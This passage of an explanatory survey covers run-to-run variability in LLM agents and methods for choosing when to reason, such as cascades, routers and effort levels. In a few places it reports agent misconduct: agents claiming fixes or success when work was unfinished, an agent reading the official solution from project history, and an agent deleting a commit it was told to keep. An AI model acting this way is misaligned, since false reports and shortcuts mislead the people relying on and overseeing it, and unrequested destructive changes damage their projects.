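However, this mattered on fewer problems when models used reasoning. The share of problems with fewer than half the answers correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models used reasoning. Voting added fewer points for the reasoning models only because they made fewer errors before the vote.

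Giving more weight to answers that seem more confident did not fix repeated errors. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight model configurations on five problem sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an ordinary majority vote. The weighted and unweighted votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, one confidence signal, a higher probability assigned to the final answer, predicted that the answer was correct with thinking off but wrong with thinking on.

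## How does variability build up over an agent's many steps?

When a chatbot picks a different word, the user usually gets a differently worded answer. In an agent, that word may be part of a tool call, and the agent then receives a different result and continues from there. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a small difference between two runs can therefore affect everything that follows, which is called path dependence.

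In the main example, a customer-support agent handles a disputed refund. With the example's invented probabilities, the agent first looks up the order 63.7% of the time, passes the case to a person 20.2%, asks for clarification 14.2% and refuses 1.9%. Two runs would then make the same first move 47% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise this to 76%. If the first moves differ, one run may have the order record while the other is waiting for a colleague, so their next decisions start from different information.

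Runs can also diverge for reasons outside the model, such as a live database that changes or a request that times out. Fixing the model's random seed does not prevent these differences.

An agent can often recover from a poor start, but recovery takes steps, and most agents have a limited number, so a less efficient run can fail where a more efficient one succeeds. If a task needs 30 steps and the limit is 50, an agent can still finish after a 10-step detour but not after a 25-step one.

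### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent and the agent corrects none of them, it completes the task

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

of the time. With 100 steps, the figure is 37%. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, the success rate over 20 steps rises to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%.

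*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to explain why agents rarely finish long office tasks. The benchmark has 106 tasks in 23 real business applications, such as accounting and customer-management software, which the agent operates through a web browser. Most tasks take more than 100 steps, and each has a list of checks on the final state of the applications. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the available credit but passed every check on only 3.8% of tasks. Even if each check had an independent 95% chance of passing, an agent would pass every check in a 12-check task only 54% of the time.

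In practice, however, checks within a task tend to pass or fail together, partly because some tasks are easier and partly because later steps depend on earlier ones. If each check independently had a 43.9% chance of passing, an agent would pass ten out of ten only 0.03% of the time, far less often than Opus 4.7 completed tasks.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to record invoices and a payment for a company in an accounting program. It entered a contact person's name along with the company's, so the program created a customer record for the person. The agent then attached all the invoices and the payment to this wrong record. It lost 10 of the 33 points because of the mistake, although the check on the customer record was worth only 1. Fifty-two steps after creating the record, the agent opened a balance report that showed the person's name with the company in brackets, and took this as confirmation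 that everything was correct.

An agent can also notice an error and still fail to fix it. In another task, the same model detected that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It tried to correct the date but never checked whether the correction had worked. Its final summary gave the right date even though the bill was still dated 19 March.

### One model, three different results

Shi and colleagues also ran some models three times on the same task, resetting the applications to the same state before each run. These are some of the scores, from 0 to 1:

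| Model | Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Staff grievance | 0.214 | 0.679 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Expense claim | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Expense claim | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Expense claim | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Sonnet's worst run passed no checks. Its best run completed the work in the personnel software, recorded the expenses and created the follow-up tasks. That run failed at event ticketing but continued with the parts that did not depend on ticketing.

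The researchers attribute such differences to path dependence. An agent has to decide which application to open first, how to interpret an unclear form field, and whether to retry a failed operation or move on. A run that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough steps left for the rest of the task. The researchers report that scores vary most on complex tasks with several applications, because these contain more such decisions.

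This explanation is plausible, but only individual cases support it. Tasks with more applications also tend to be longer and have more checks, so the number of applications may not be the cause. Difficulty also does not always increase variation, because an agent that gets stuck at the same point every time, as Doubao may have done, is consistent. The study measured multi-step runs but did not compare the same model with more and less reasoning.

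### The same average, different reliability

Pass^k, a standard measure of whether an agent succeeds repeatedly, is the probability that it succeeds on a task in all of k independent runs. If the agent's success rate on a task is p, pass^k for that task is pᵏ, and the overall figure is the average across tasks. Pass@k, by contrast, is the probability of at least one success in k runs.

Two agents can both average 90% success over ten tasks in different ways. One might always complete the same nine tasks and never the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of completing each task.

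| | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in one fixed task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Failures spread over all tasks | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.99999 |

The second agent is better if a user can retry and recognise a good result, and worse if every run has to work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that failures in a fixed set of tasks are easier to manage. A developer can investigate those tasks or send them to a person, but cannot do this when any task might fail.

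They measure outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, because this measure, unlike error-incoherence, does not depend on whether an agent's usual result is right or wrong. Developers therefore need to read it together with accuracy. The score is also too high on average when there are few runs. With five runs per task, as in this study, an agent with a true score of 0 would average 0.2.

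Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent uses the same kinds of action equally often in each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its use of resources varies. To score the last of these, they divide the standard deviation of each resource's use by its mean, average these ratios to get v, and calculate e⁻ᵛ. If the standard deviation is typically half the mean, the agent scores about 0.61.

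### Which parts of a run vary

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separates an agent's behaviour into three layers: the sequence of tools it calls, the arguments it gives them, and its final response to the user. For example, if a user asks an agent to email Alice about a meeting, the sequence might be "look up contact, send email", and the arguments would include her address and the text of the message.

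Yagubyan hypothesized that tool sequences vary less than arguments because training gives a clearer signal about the right procedure than about the exact values to use. To test this, Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks with simulated tools and ran each task ten times per model at temperature 1.0. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

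| Layer | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tool sequence | Similarity between two runs, from 0 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Arguments | Share of values that match, from 0 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Final response | Runs with exactly the same text | Under 5% |

The results fit the hypothesis, but part of the gap comes from how the two scores work. The sequence score is based on how many tools one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run into the other. The argument score compares calls in the same position and gives zero whenever the tools differ. Suppose one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, while another skips the search but makes the other two calls identically. Their sequence similarity is 0.67, but their argument score is 0 because the skipped search shifts every later call by one place.

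Some variation in arguments is also harmless. For example, two emails with the same recipient and subject but differently worded messages get a score of 0.5, because two of their four distinct values match.

Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", had a larger effect. Argument consistency was 0.52 on vague tasks and 0.72 on clearer ones, while sequence similarity was 0.79 on vague tasks and 0.89 on clearer ones. Rewriting an unclear request may therefore improve consistency more than changing the model, although only four tasks were vague.

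Runs succeeded more often when the tool sequence was stable. The agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly when sequence similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% when similarity was lower. Argument consistency did not significantly predict success. The link between stable sequences and success is partly built into the scoring rules, since a run that omits a required tool counts as a failure. Harder tasks could also lower both consistency and success.

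Yagubyan found that when runs differed, the first difference appeared in the first two steps 60% of the time, and suggested monitoring an agent by comparing its first two tool calls with those of a reference run. However, even the tasks labelled hard took only three calls on average, so runs had little opportunity to diverge later, and the finding is weak evidence about runs of 100 steps.

The study did not test the effect of reasoning. Yagubyan had results for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on only 7 of the 19 tasks and left them out of the averages.

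### Agents at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero does not make a long run repeatable. *ReasonBENCH* found this for ReAct and search strategies, and *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found it for a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent repeatedly attempted tasks from OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, with a limit of 50 steps. At temperature zero, it succeeded in 20.1% of single attempts, but it solved 38.6% of tasks at least once in 16 attempts. If 20.1% is the average over all 16 attempts, the agent succeeded only about half the time on the tasks it solved at least once.

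The starting conditions were nearly identical, with small differences such as the system date. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is very sensitive to such details. They looked into the varying results and identified three causes:

- **Different routes:** to reopen a closed browser tab, the agent sometimes pressed a keyboard shortcut, which takes one step, and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many.
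- **Small omissions:** in one run it changed a setting correctly but forgot to click "Save".
- **A changing environment:** network delays and occasional tests for human users altered what appeared on the screen.

The third cause would remain even if the model's output were perfectly repeatable for the same input.

In a separate test at temperature 0.1, raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps increased single-attempt success by only 1.5 points, from 16.9% to 18.4%. The share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 4.6 points, from 34.6% to 39.2%. With the extra steps, the agent could solve more tasks, but not reliably.

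The agent wrote a thought before every action in these tests, so they do not show how much of the variation came from reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that extra attempts helped models trained on detailed reasoning much more than models without it. This could mean that reasoning leads an agent to try more varied solutions, but the models had different training, and a weaker model may be capable of solving fewer tasks.

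### Do stronger or reasoning models vary less?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from three companies, released over about two years. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Newer models were much more accurate, but outcome consistency remained low throughout. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order.

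Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Another reason may be that a model that fails consistently also gets a high consistency score. The researchers use this to explain why some models became more consistent on harder GAIA tasks.

Models trained to reason had higher overall reliability scores, which also cover robustness to disruptions and how well a model judges its own chances of success, but they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the comparison is mostly between different models, not between the same model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes.

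The temperature settings also put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models do not let users change it, so those models ran at their default temperature. Any extra randomness would have made reasoning look less consistent than it is.

### Reasoning effort and repeated decisions

*The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) varied reasoning effort within the same model and repeated the calls. It shows how small changes in a model's output can become different actions, but it does not measure multi-step runs, because the models made each decision in a single call.

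Chen and Wang had three models score 100 US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024, based on the stocks' expected returns over the next five trading days. A fixed rule then bought the ten stocks with the highest scores and bet against the ten with the lowest. The models received numerical data, news, or news with the company names removed. On 48 of the 241 days, Chen and Wang obtained three sets of scores from identical requests. The table compares the results of these repeated requests for two of the models on numerical data.

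| Model and effort | Correlation between scores | Overlap of chosen stocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 0.946 | 0.642 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 0.946 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 0.858 | 0.515 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, low | 0.741 | 0.359 |

Overlap between two selections is the number of stocks in both divided by the number in either. Pairs of GPT's selections shared about 16 of their 20 stocks. For Gemini, the number of shared stocks fell from about 14 to about 11 with more reasoning, and overlap also fell with both kinds of news. Neither model chose exactly the same set twice on any date.

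Even when the correlation is high, the choices can differ because the rule depends on a cutoff. If the tenth and eleventh stocks have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in either score can swap them. An agent faces a similar cutoff whenever it must turn a slight preference into a single action.

GPT's consistency may have stayed level because it barely reasoned more. It used 371,323 reasoning tokens in total, or about 92 per call at the low setting if the "none" setting used no reasoning tokens. Gemini averaged about 980 per call across its two settings. Similarly, in the medical-scan study by Hong and colleagues, thinking made the model with long reasoning less consistent and hardly affected the one with short reasoning. Four models across two studies are too few to show that reasoning length is the cause.

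The effect of reasoning on returns also varied between repetitions. With company names removed, low reasoning effort changed GPT's daily return by +5.8, −6.7 and −2.4 hundredths of a percentage point in the three repetitions. From a single repetition, a researcher could have concluded either that reasoning helped or that it hurt.

For the third model, DeepSeek-Flash, low effort reduced returns on the same kind of news in all three repetitions, by an average of 9.0 hundredths of a point. Over the whole year, however, the estimated effect was a gain of 1.4 hundredths, with a margin of error that included a loss. Repeating the calls measures how much the model varies but adds no new market days, so the consistent reduction may be specific to those 48 dates.

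When an agent designs a whole trading strategy, a change in reasoning effort can lead to a larger change in behaviour. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), the strategies GPT-6 Astra designed at its two highest effort settings held only cash on 70% to 75% of days. Six of the nine models tested scored best below their highest setting.

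## How can a system decide when to reason and when to answer at once?

Step-by-step reasoning adds cost and delay to every request, but it changes the outcome of only some. A system that could identify those requests and reason only on them would avoid most of the expense. The three main designs for this differ in what information the system has when it chooses.

Before the system attempts an answer, a router estimates from the request whether a direct answer will be good enough, then runs only the path it has chosen. The request gives it little information about difficulty, because a short question that looks simple can be very hard.

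A cascade always runs the fast path first, checks the answer, and runs the slow path only if the check fails. The decision is based on an actual answer, but it requires a reliable check, and a request whose answer fails the check has to wait for both paths.

Developers can also train a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly. It may decide before it answers, as a router does. Or it may answer briefly, check the answer and reason further if it finds a mistake, which is a cascade within one model.

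### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose the fast path costs 1 unit and solves 80% of requests, the slow path costs 10, and a free and perfect check shows whether the fast answer is right. Every request pays 1, and the 20% that fail pay another 10, so the average cost is

1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3

This costs less than a third as much as always using the slow path. Accuracy depends on how many of the fast path's failures the slow path can solve. The fast path fails on 20% of requests, so overall accuracy is 90% if the slow path solves half of those and 98% if it solves nine in ten. A developer therefore needs to measure the slow path on the requests that the fast path gets wrong, where its success rate is usually lower than its overall average.

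More generally, if the fast path costs c and solves a share p of requests, and the slow path costs C, the cascade costs c + (1 − p)C on average. This is less than the cost of always using the slow path when p exceeds c/C, which is only 10% in this example. A perfect router would cost 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, slightly less than the cascade, because it would skip fast attempts that would fail.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose the check rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It then sends 22% of requests to the slow path, and the average cost rises only from 3 to 3.2. But the wrong answers it accepts never reach the slow path. If the slow path solves 95% of the requests whose correct answers the check rejected, overall accuracy falls from 90% to about 87% in the first case and from 98% to about 92% in the second. A check that costs 1 unit would add a third to the original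 cost of 3.

### Routing by similar past questions

*Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents BoundaryRouter, which chooses between one call to GPT-4o and a full research agent. In the paper's example, the single call answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly in 2.1 seconds. The agent searched and reasoned for 123.9 seconds and gave the same answer.

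The router uses a small memory of past questions instead of being trained. To build it, the researchers ran both systems on 87 questions, 30 from GAIA and 57 from the exam questions in MMLU. They stored each question with both answers and both response times, but not the correct answer, since a new system often has none to learn from. When a new question arrives, the router retrieves the stored questions most similar in wording and meaning. A language model then follows fixed steps: it compares the new question with the stored ones, judges which system did better on each, infers a pattern, and chooses a system.

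The memory questions also served as one of the test sets, so the fairest results come from a separate set of 87 new questions:

| | MMLU accuracy | GAIA accuracy | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 86% | 23% | 64% | 4.5 s |
| Agent | 98% | 67% | 87% | 232 s |
| BoundaryRouter | 88% | 57% | 77% | 92 s |

The router achieved more than half of the agent's accuracy gain over the single call in about 40% of the agent's time. Much of this gain may come from distinguishing GAIA questions from MMLU questions. A rule that sent every GAIA question to the agent and every MMLU question to the single call would have scored 79% in an average of 138 seconds, slightly more accurate than the router but slower. Within MMLU, the agent got seven more questions right than the single call, while the router had a net gain of only one. When Wang and colleagues tried 14 models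 as the router, none was good at identifying the new MMLU questions that needed the agent (F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.38).

They also tested simpler versions of the router, so the results cover three of the four combinations in the two-by-two design. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well each version chose between the two systems on the new questions.

| What the router did | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
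|---|---|---|---|
| Chose at once, without past cases | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Chose at once, with past cases | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Reasoned first, with past cases | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

When the prompt contained past cases, asking for explicit reasoning helped all three models. The cases helped only GPT-5. The paper describes the full method as the best on new questions for all three models, but Gemini did better without cases, and Claude did just as well without them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason by default, so their "immediate" choices may have involved hidden reasoning.

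### Routing by estimated difficulty

A router can have more than two paths. In *ODAR*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a small model to estimate a question's difficulty from 0 to 1, based on 24 features of its structure and meaning. They trained it to predict the average of two quantities: how long people take to solve the question, relative to the longest time in the data, and how often the fast model gets it wrong.

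Below 0.3, GPT-5.1 answers alone. From 0.3 to 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks the answer with a second call. At 0.7 or above, Claude writes five more answers, and the system picks the one of the six with the best score, based on how probable and how steady the model's word choices were. The three paths handle 41%, 35% and 24% of questions, so the average number of calls is

0.41 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.24 × 6 = 2.55

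A vote over five answers would take about twice as many calls. Hard questions, however, account for a larger share of the time than of the calls. At the published response times (1.8 seconds for a fast call, 6.4 for a slow one and 32 for five slow ones), the average question takes about 12 seconds if the calls run one after another. The 24% of questions on the longest path account for about 70% of that time, so a small change in the upper threshold could change the total time considerably.

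The accuracy figures call for caution because Ma and colleagues report 98.2% on the MATH competition problems, which is surprisingly high for answers limited to 512 or 1,024 tokens.

### An audit of single-pass decision models

A router that is itself a large language model can be slow and expensive. Some companies therefore sell small models that read a request and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating text. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) tested two of them, the open-weight LAYA and the commercial JEV, on 11 kinds of decision that agent software makes, such as which model to call, which tool to use and whether a retrieved text is relevant. Both models received identical inputs in 7,283 cases. JEV was more accurate on nine of the 11 kinds, by 11 to 46 percentage points.

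Neither JEV nor LAYA did better than chance at routing requests to a cheap or a strong language model. Li labelled each of 400 requests "cheap" if both a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 had solved it, and "strong" if only GPT-4 had. JEV chose "cheap" for 99.5% of the requests and was right half the time, which is what a constant answer would score. When Li reversed the order of the options, the share of requests for which LAYA chose "cheap" rose from 58.5% to 82.3%, so its choices depended partly on the order.

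Most of the requests were multiple-choice questions that each language model had answered only once. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some of the "cheap" labels reflect luck, and nobody knows what accuracy a perfect router could have reached. The result therefore doesn't show that routing is impossible, but it is a good reason for a team to test a decision model on its own requests before relying on it to route them.

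JEV did much better at tool selection. It was right at least 98.8% of the time with up to 50 randomly chosen tools, while LAYA fell from 100% with two tools to 53.8% with 50. LAYA's software divides a fixed amount of text among the options, which leaves about four tokens to describe each of 50 tools. Li then replaced the random alternatives with tools similar to the right one. JEV's score fell to 84.5%, mostly because several tools were now equally suitable. When only one tool was suitable, JEV scored 98.9% and LAYA 61.6%.

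Li also audited the first version of the study and found errors that had made the models look better or worse than they were:

| First claim | After the audit | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests with JEV cuts the cost of safety review by 23.9% | It cuts the cost by 4.3% | Li left out the cost of running JEV |
| With a gate on retrieved text, 45% to 58% of results are correct | 97.9% of answerable questions still reach the language model | Li reported the gate's own accuracy as the whole system's |
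| Gates miss 5% of the cases they should catch | They can miss up to 17% on new data | Li chose and tested the thresholds on the same data |
| Attack detectors raise more false alarms on text from tools | JEV raises none on text that normally comes from tools | Li had pasted users' questions into tool results |
| JEV is about 10 times slower than LAYA | JEV takes 83 to 325 milliseconds and LAYA 31 to 200 | Li had used one location and one computer |

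The cost error matters most to anyone building a router. In that test, JEV screened every request and released the clearly harmless ones, so a language model had to review only 65.6% of all requests, which cut the cost of review by 23.9%. But each JEV call cost about 20% as much as a review, so screening every request used up almost all of the saving. With a more cautious threshold, the combined system cost 4.7% more than the language model alone.

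A gate saves money only if it costs less to run than the slow-path processing it avoids. JEV had little room to save because the reviewer was already cheap, at $72 per million requests. The same gate would add almost nothing to the cost of an agent that runs for two minutes, so it could save money there if it routed well. Even with a cheap reviewer, the gate could still be worth using for speed, since it released more than a third of the requests in about 0.3 seconds, without a review that takes several seconds.

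### Does higher effort fail where lower effort succeeds?

A cascade can use the same model for both paths, with low reasoning effort on the fast path and high effort on the slow one. Whether it should discard successful low-effort results depends on how reliably high effort would succeed on the same tasks. Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested this with eight models in October 2026 (*What Effort Level Should I Choose?*). They used exam questions from AIME and GPQA, and agent tasks from Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (44 software changes).

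Models usually solved more Terminal-Bench tasks at higher effort, but every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. The published totals imply that GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5 tasks this way (about 7% of those it had solved at its lowest setting), Claude Sonnet 5 lost 6 (about 12%) and Kimi K3 lost 10 (about 14%). From its second-highest setting to its highest, Sol lost 8 tasks and gained 5, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

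Each model attempted each agent task only once per setting, so chance alone would produce many such losses. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort

0.7 × 0.3 = 21%

of the time, although effort makes no difference to it.

To examine this, Sun and colleagues analysed four runs per setting on 113 longer software tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. Losses still occurred between every pair of neighbouring settings. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between its "high" and "extra high" settings.

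Losses can still arise by chance under this stricter rule. A model with a 30% chance of success at both settings would solve a task at least once in four runs 76% of the time and fail all four runs 24% of the time, so it would show a loss on 18% of such tasks. Sun and colleagues report that the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they do not claim that higher effort makes any particular task harder. The repeated runs therefore do not distinguish the losses from normal variation between runs. However, a failure matters just as much to someone who gets only one run, whatever its cause.

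Other studies suggest the benefit of more reasoning effort depends on the model. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical devices from images, high effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on 200 questions from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Both changes exceed two standard errors if the questions are independent. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), where agents repair faulty software systems, the average success rate of eight models rose from 39.2% at low effort to 43.8% at maximum effort, while the cost of a run more than doubled. The margin of error on that gain is wide enough to include a loss of 4.8 points.

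### What extra effort pays for

Higher effort costs more even on tasks that don't need it. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Reasoning accounted for only part of this increase. The number of model calls per task also roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and the agent reread a growing history on each call.

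Turning reasoning off sometimes made runs more expensive. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it solved at every setting, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. An agent's fast path may therefore be faster with a little reasoning than with none.

Extra effort also changed how the agents solved problems. In SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history sometimes contained the official solution, which Sol read in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. Sol's success rate on the original version rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it was 59.1% at both settings. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 44 tasks, but a team that chose an effort level from the original scores could have paid more than four times as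 much for little benefit.

### Escalating after a failure

Sun and colleagues then calculated how a simple cascade would have performed. It starts at the lowest reasoning setting and, if an external check rejects the result, makes a new attempt at the highest. Compared with always using the highest setting on Terminal-Bench, the cascade would have raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. It would have raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%.

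The cascade matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark, but the method guaranteed this. The researchers built the cascade from existing runs and assumed a perfect check, so it succeeded whenever either the low-effort or the high-effort run did. The costs are more informative. The cascade was cheaper for every model on the exam questions and for seven of eight on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it cost more for four of the eight, including 88% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

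Part of the improvement comes from having two attempts, whatever their effort levels. Sun and colleagues tested this on DeepSWE by comparing the cascade with two low-effort attempts and with two high-effort ones. In each case, the second attempt ran only if the first failed. The table shows the success rate and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
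|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

For Sol, the cascade cost 37% less than two high-effort attempts, and its solve rate was 3 points lower. Luna almost never succeeded at low effort, so the cascade's first attempt was usually wasted, and its solve rate was 13.5 points lower. GLM-5.2's lowest reasoning setting is already "high", so the two paths were too similar in cost for the cascade to save much.

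All these figures assume a perfect check. On an exam question, such a check would require having the answer already, so the savings on AIME and GPQA are hypothetical. Software is a more realistic case because a project's tests can reject a faulty change. An agent's own checks are a weaker substitute. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort than at its lower setting, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit that the task required it to keep. The lower-effort run passed. In *Incident-Arena*, agents tended to report success once the alarm stopped, even when the repair was unfinished, and more reasoning did not correct this. A cascade that used the alarm as its check would have accepted those repairs too.

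A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Li tested a cascade in which LAYA made each decision if it was at least 90% confident and otherwise passed the decision to JEV. This nearly halved spending on JEV but lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.7%, since 26% of LAYA's confident answers were wrong. The cascade saved $16 per million decisions, which would rarely justify the loss of accuracy.

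### Counting the user's time

A comparison based only on the provider's bill leaves out the time that people spend waiting. Sun and colleagues estimate the full cost of a task as

full cost = provider's bill + w × N / (3600 × r)

where N is the number of tokens the model generates, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is the value of an hour of the user's time. They set w at $33.54, the average hourly wage in the United States.

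Including the user's time raises the cost at extra-high effort from $1.24 to $4.62 for the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting. The increase corresponds to about six minutes of waiting. On Terminal-Bench, including the user's time also raises the saving from a cascade from 4.8% to 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but lowers it from 30.5% to 19.6% for Kimi K3.

The formula assumes the user does nothing else while the model generates text, so it overstates the cost for people who work on something else in the meantime. It also leaves out the time tools take to run, which can be long for an agent. For a task that runs overnight, w may be close to zero, and the provider's bill is then the right measure.

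### Deciding again during a run

An agent can also need slow reasoning at only some points in a run. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a supervisor that follows another agent's web searches and intervenes when the agent loses track of its goal. In one example, the agent identifies the actress it needs with its first search, but then makes three more searches about the same film.

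After each action, the supervisor reads the history and judges with a single token, "yes" or "no", whether the next action matters much to the outcome. This fast path takes 0.3 seconds. In the slow path, the supervisor reasons for about 30 seconds and writes the agent a short note. Whether the slow path runs depends on v, the probability of "yes" relative to "no", and a threshold τ. The odds of running it are the odds of v divided by the odds of τ. For example, if v is 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and τ is 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1), the slow path runs with odds of 4 to 9, or 31% of the time.

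To train the fast path, the researchers stopped earlier runs at various points, tried four notes at each, and compared the results with runs that continued without a note. The supervisor learned to give higher values to points where a note changed the outcome more. Paglieri and colleagues' agent similarly learned when to replace its plan, but in this system a separate model makes the judgement.

The agent's average F1 score on seven sets of questions rose from 42.7 to 49.4 with a trained supervisor, which wrote about one note per task. An untrained supervisor raised the score by only 1.8 points. For a task of about six actions, the fast judgements take roughly 2 seconds in total and the note takes about 28 seconds. Reasoning after every action would take about three minutes.

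The saving comes with a smaller gain in accuracy, however. When Shen and colleagues let the trained supervisor intervene as often as possible, the gain rose from 6.7 to 17.1 points. Part of the gain may come from the supervisor being a newer and stronger model than the agent it supervised. But strength alone is not enough. In a system of five cooperating agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.1 points, while a trained one raised it by 5.3.

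### Models that choose their own mode

The simplest method is to ask the model to choose. Sun and colleagues gave each model a task description and told it to pick the lowest effort level at which it could still solve the task. This did not consistently work better than assigning levels at random. Judging difficulty from a description alone seems to be hard for both language models and small decision models.

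Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters to make the choice after a first attempt. The model goes through up to three stages when it answers a mathematics problem:

1. It answers in at most 1,000 tokens.
2. It checks that answer, using up to 6,000 tokens, and concludes "yes" or "no".
3. If the conclusion is "no", it tries again with up to 6,000 more tokens.

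The short answer still contains steps, so it is brief reasoning rather than direct answering. In a fourth training stage, the model summarises its successful long solutions and so learns to reach the same answers more briefly.

Each stage has its own reward. A model that got most answers right could collect most of the checking reward by always outputting "yes", so the researchers weighted that reward. If a fraction p of the short answers are right, a correct "yes" earns 1 − p and a correct "no" earns p. When p is 80%, a model that always outputs "yes" earns 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average, as does one that always outputs "no", while a perfect checker earns 0.32.

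The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of problems, in percent.

| Starting model | Ordinary training | Short answer only | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.9 | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.9 | 37.6 | 49.8 |

For the Qwen model, the short answers alone were better than the long answers from a model with ordinary training. The model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 needed the later stages, which added 12 points. But Chung and colleagues found that using all the stages did not save tokens. Their models generally wrote slightly more than those with ordinary training, largely because they checked the same answer repeatedly. As with JEV, the check used up what the fast path had saved. The experiments do not show whether larger models would benefit in the same way.

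Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicMind*, choose a mode before the model answers. Their system has three prompts. The fast one demands an immediate answer without reasoning, the normal one only asks the model to be helpful, and the slow one gives detailed instructions for breaking a problem into steps and checking them. Although the paper describes the model as selecting its own mode, a separate small model makes the choice, so the system is strictly a router. These are the average results with Qwen2.5-7B:

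| Mode | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 58.9% | 7 |
| Always normal | 76.3% | 134 |
| Always slow | 78.9% | 425 |
| Router | 77.5% | 138 |

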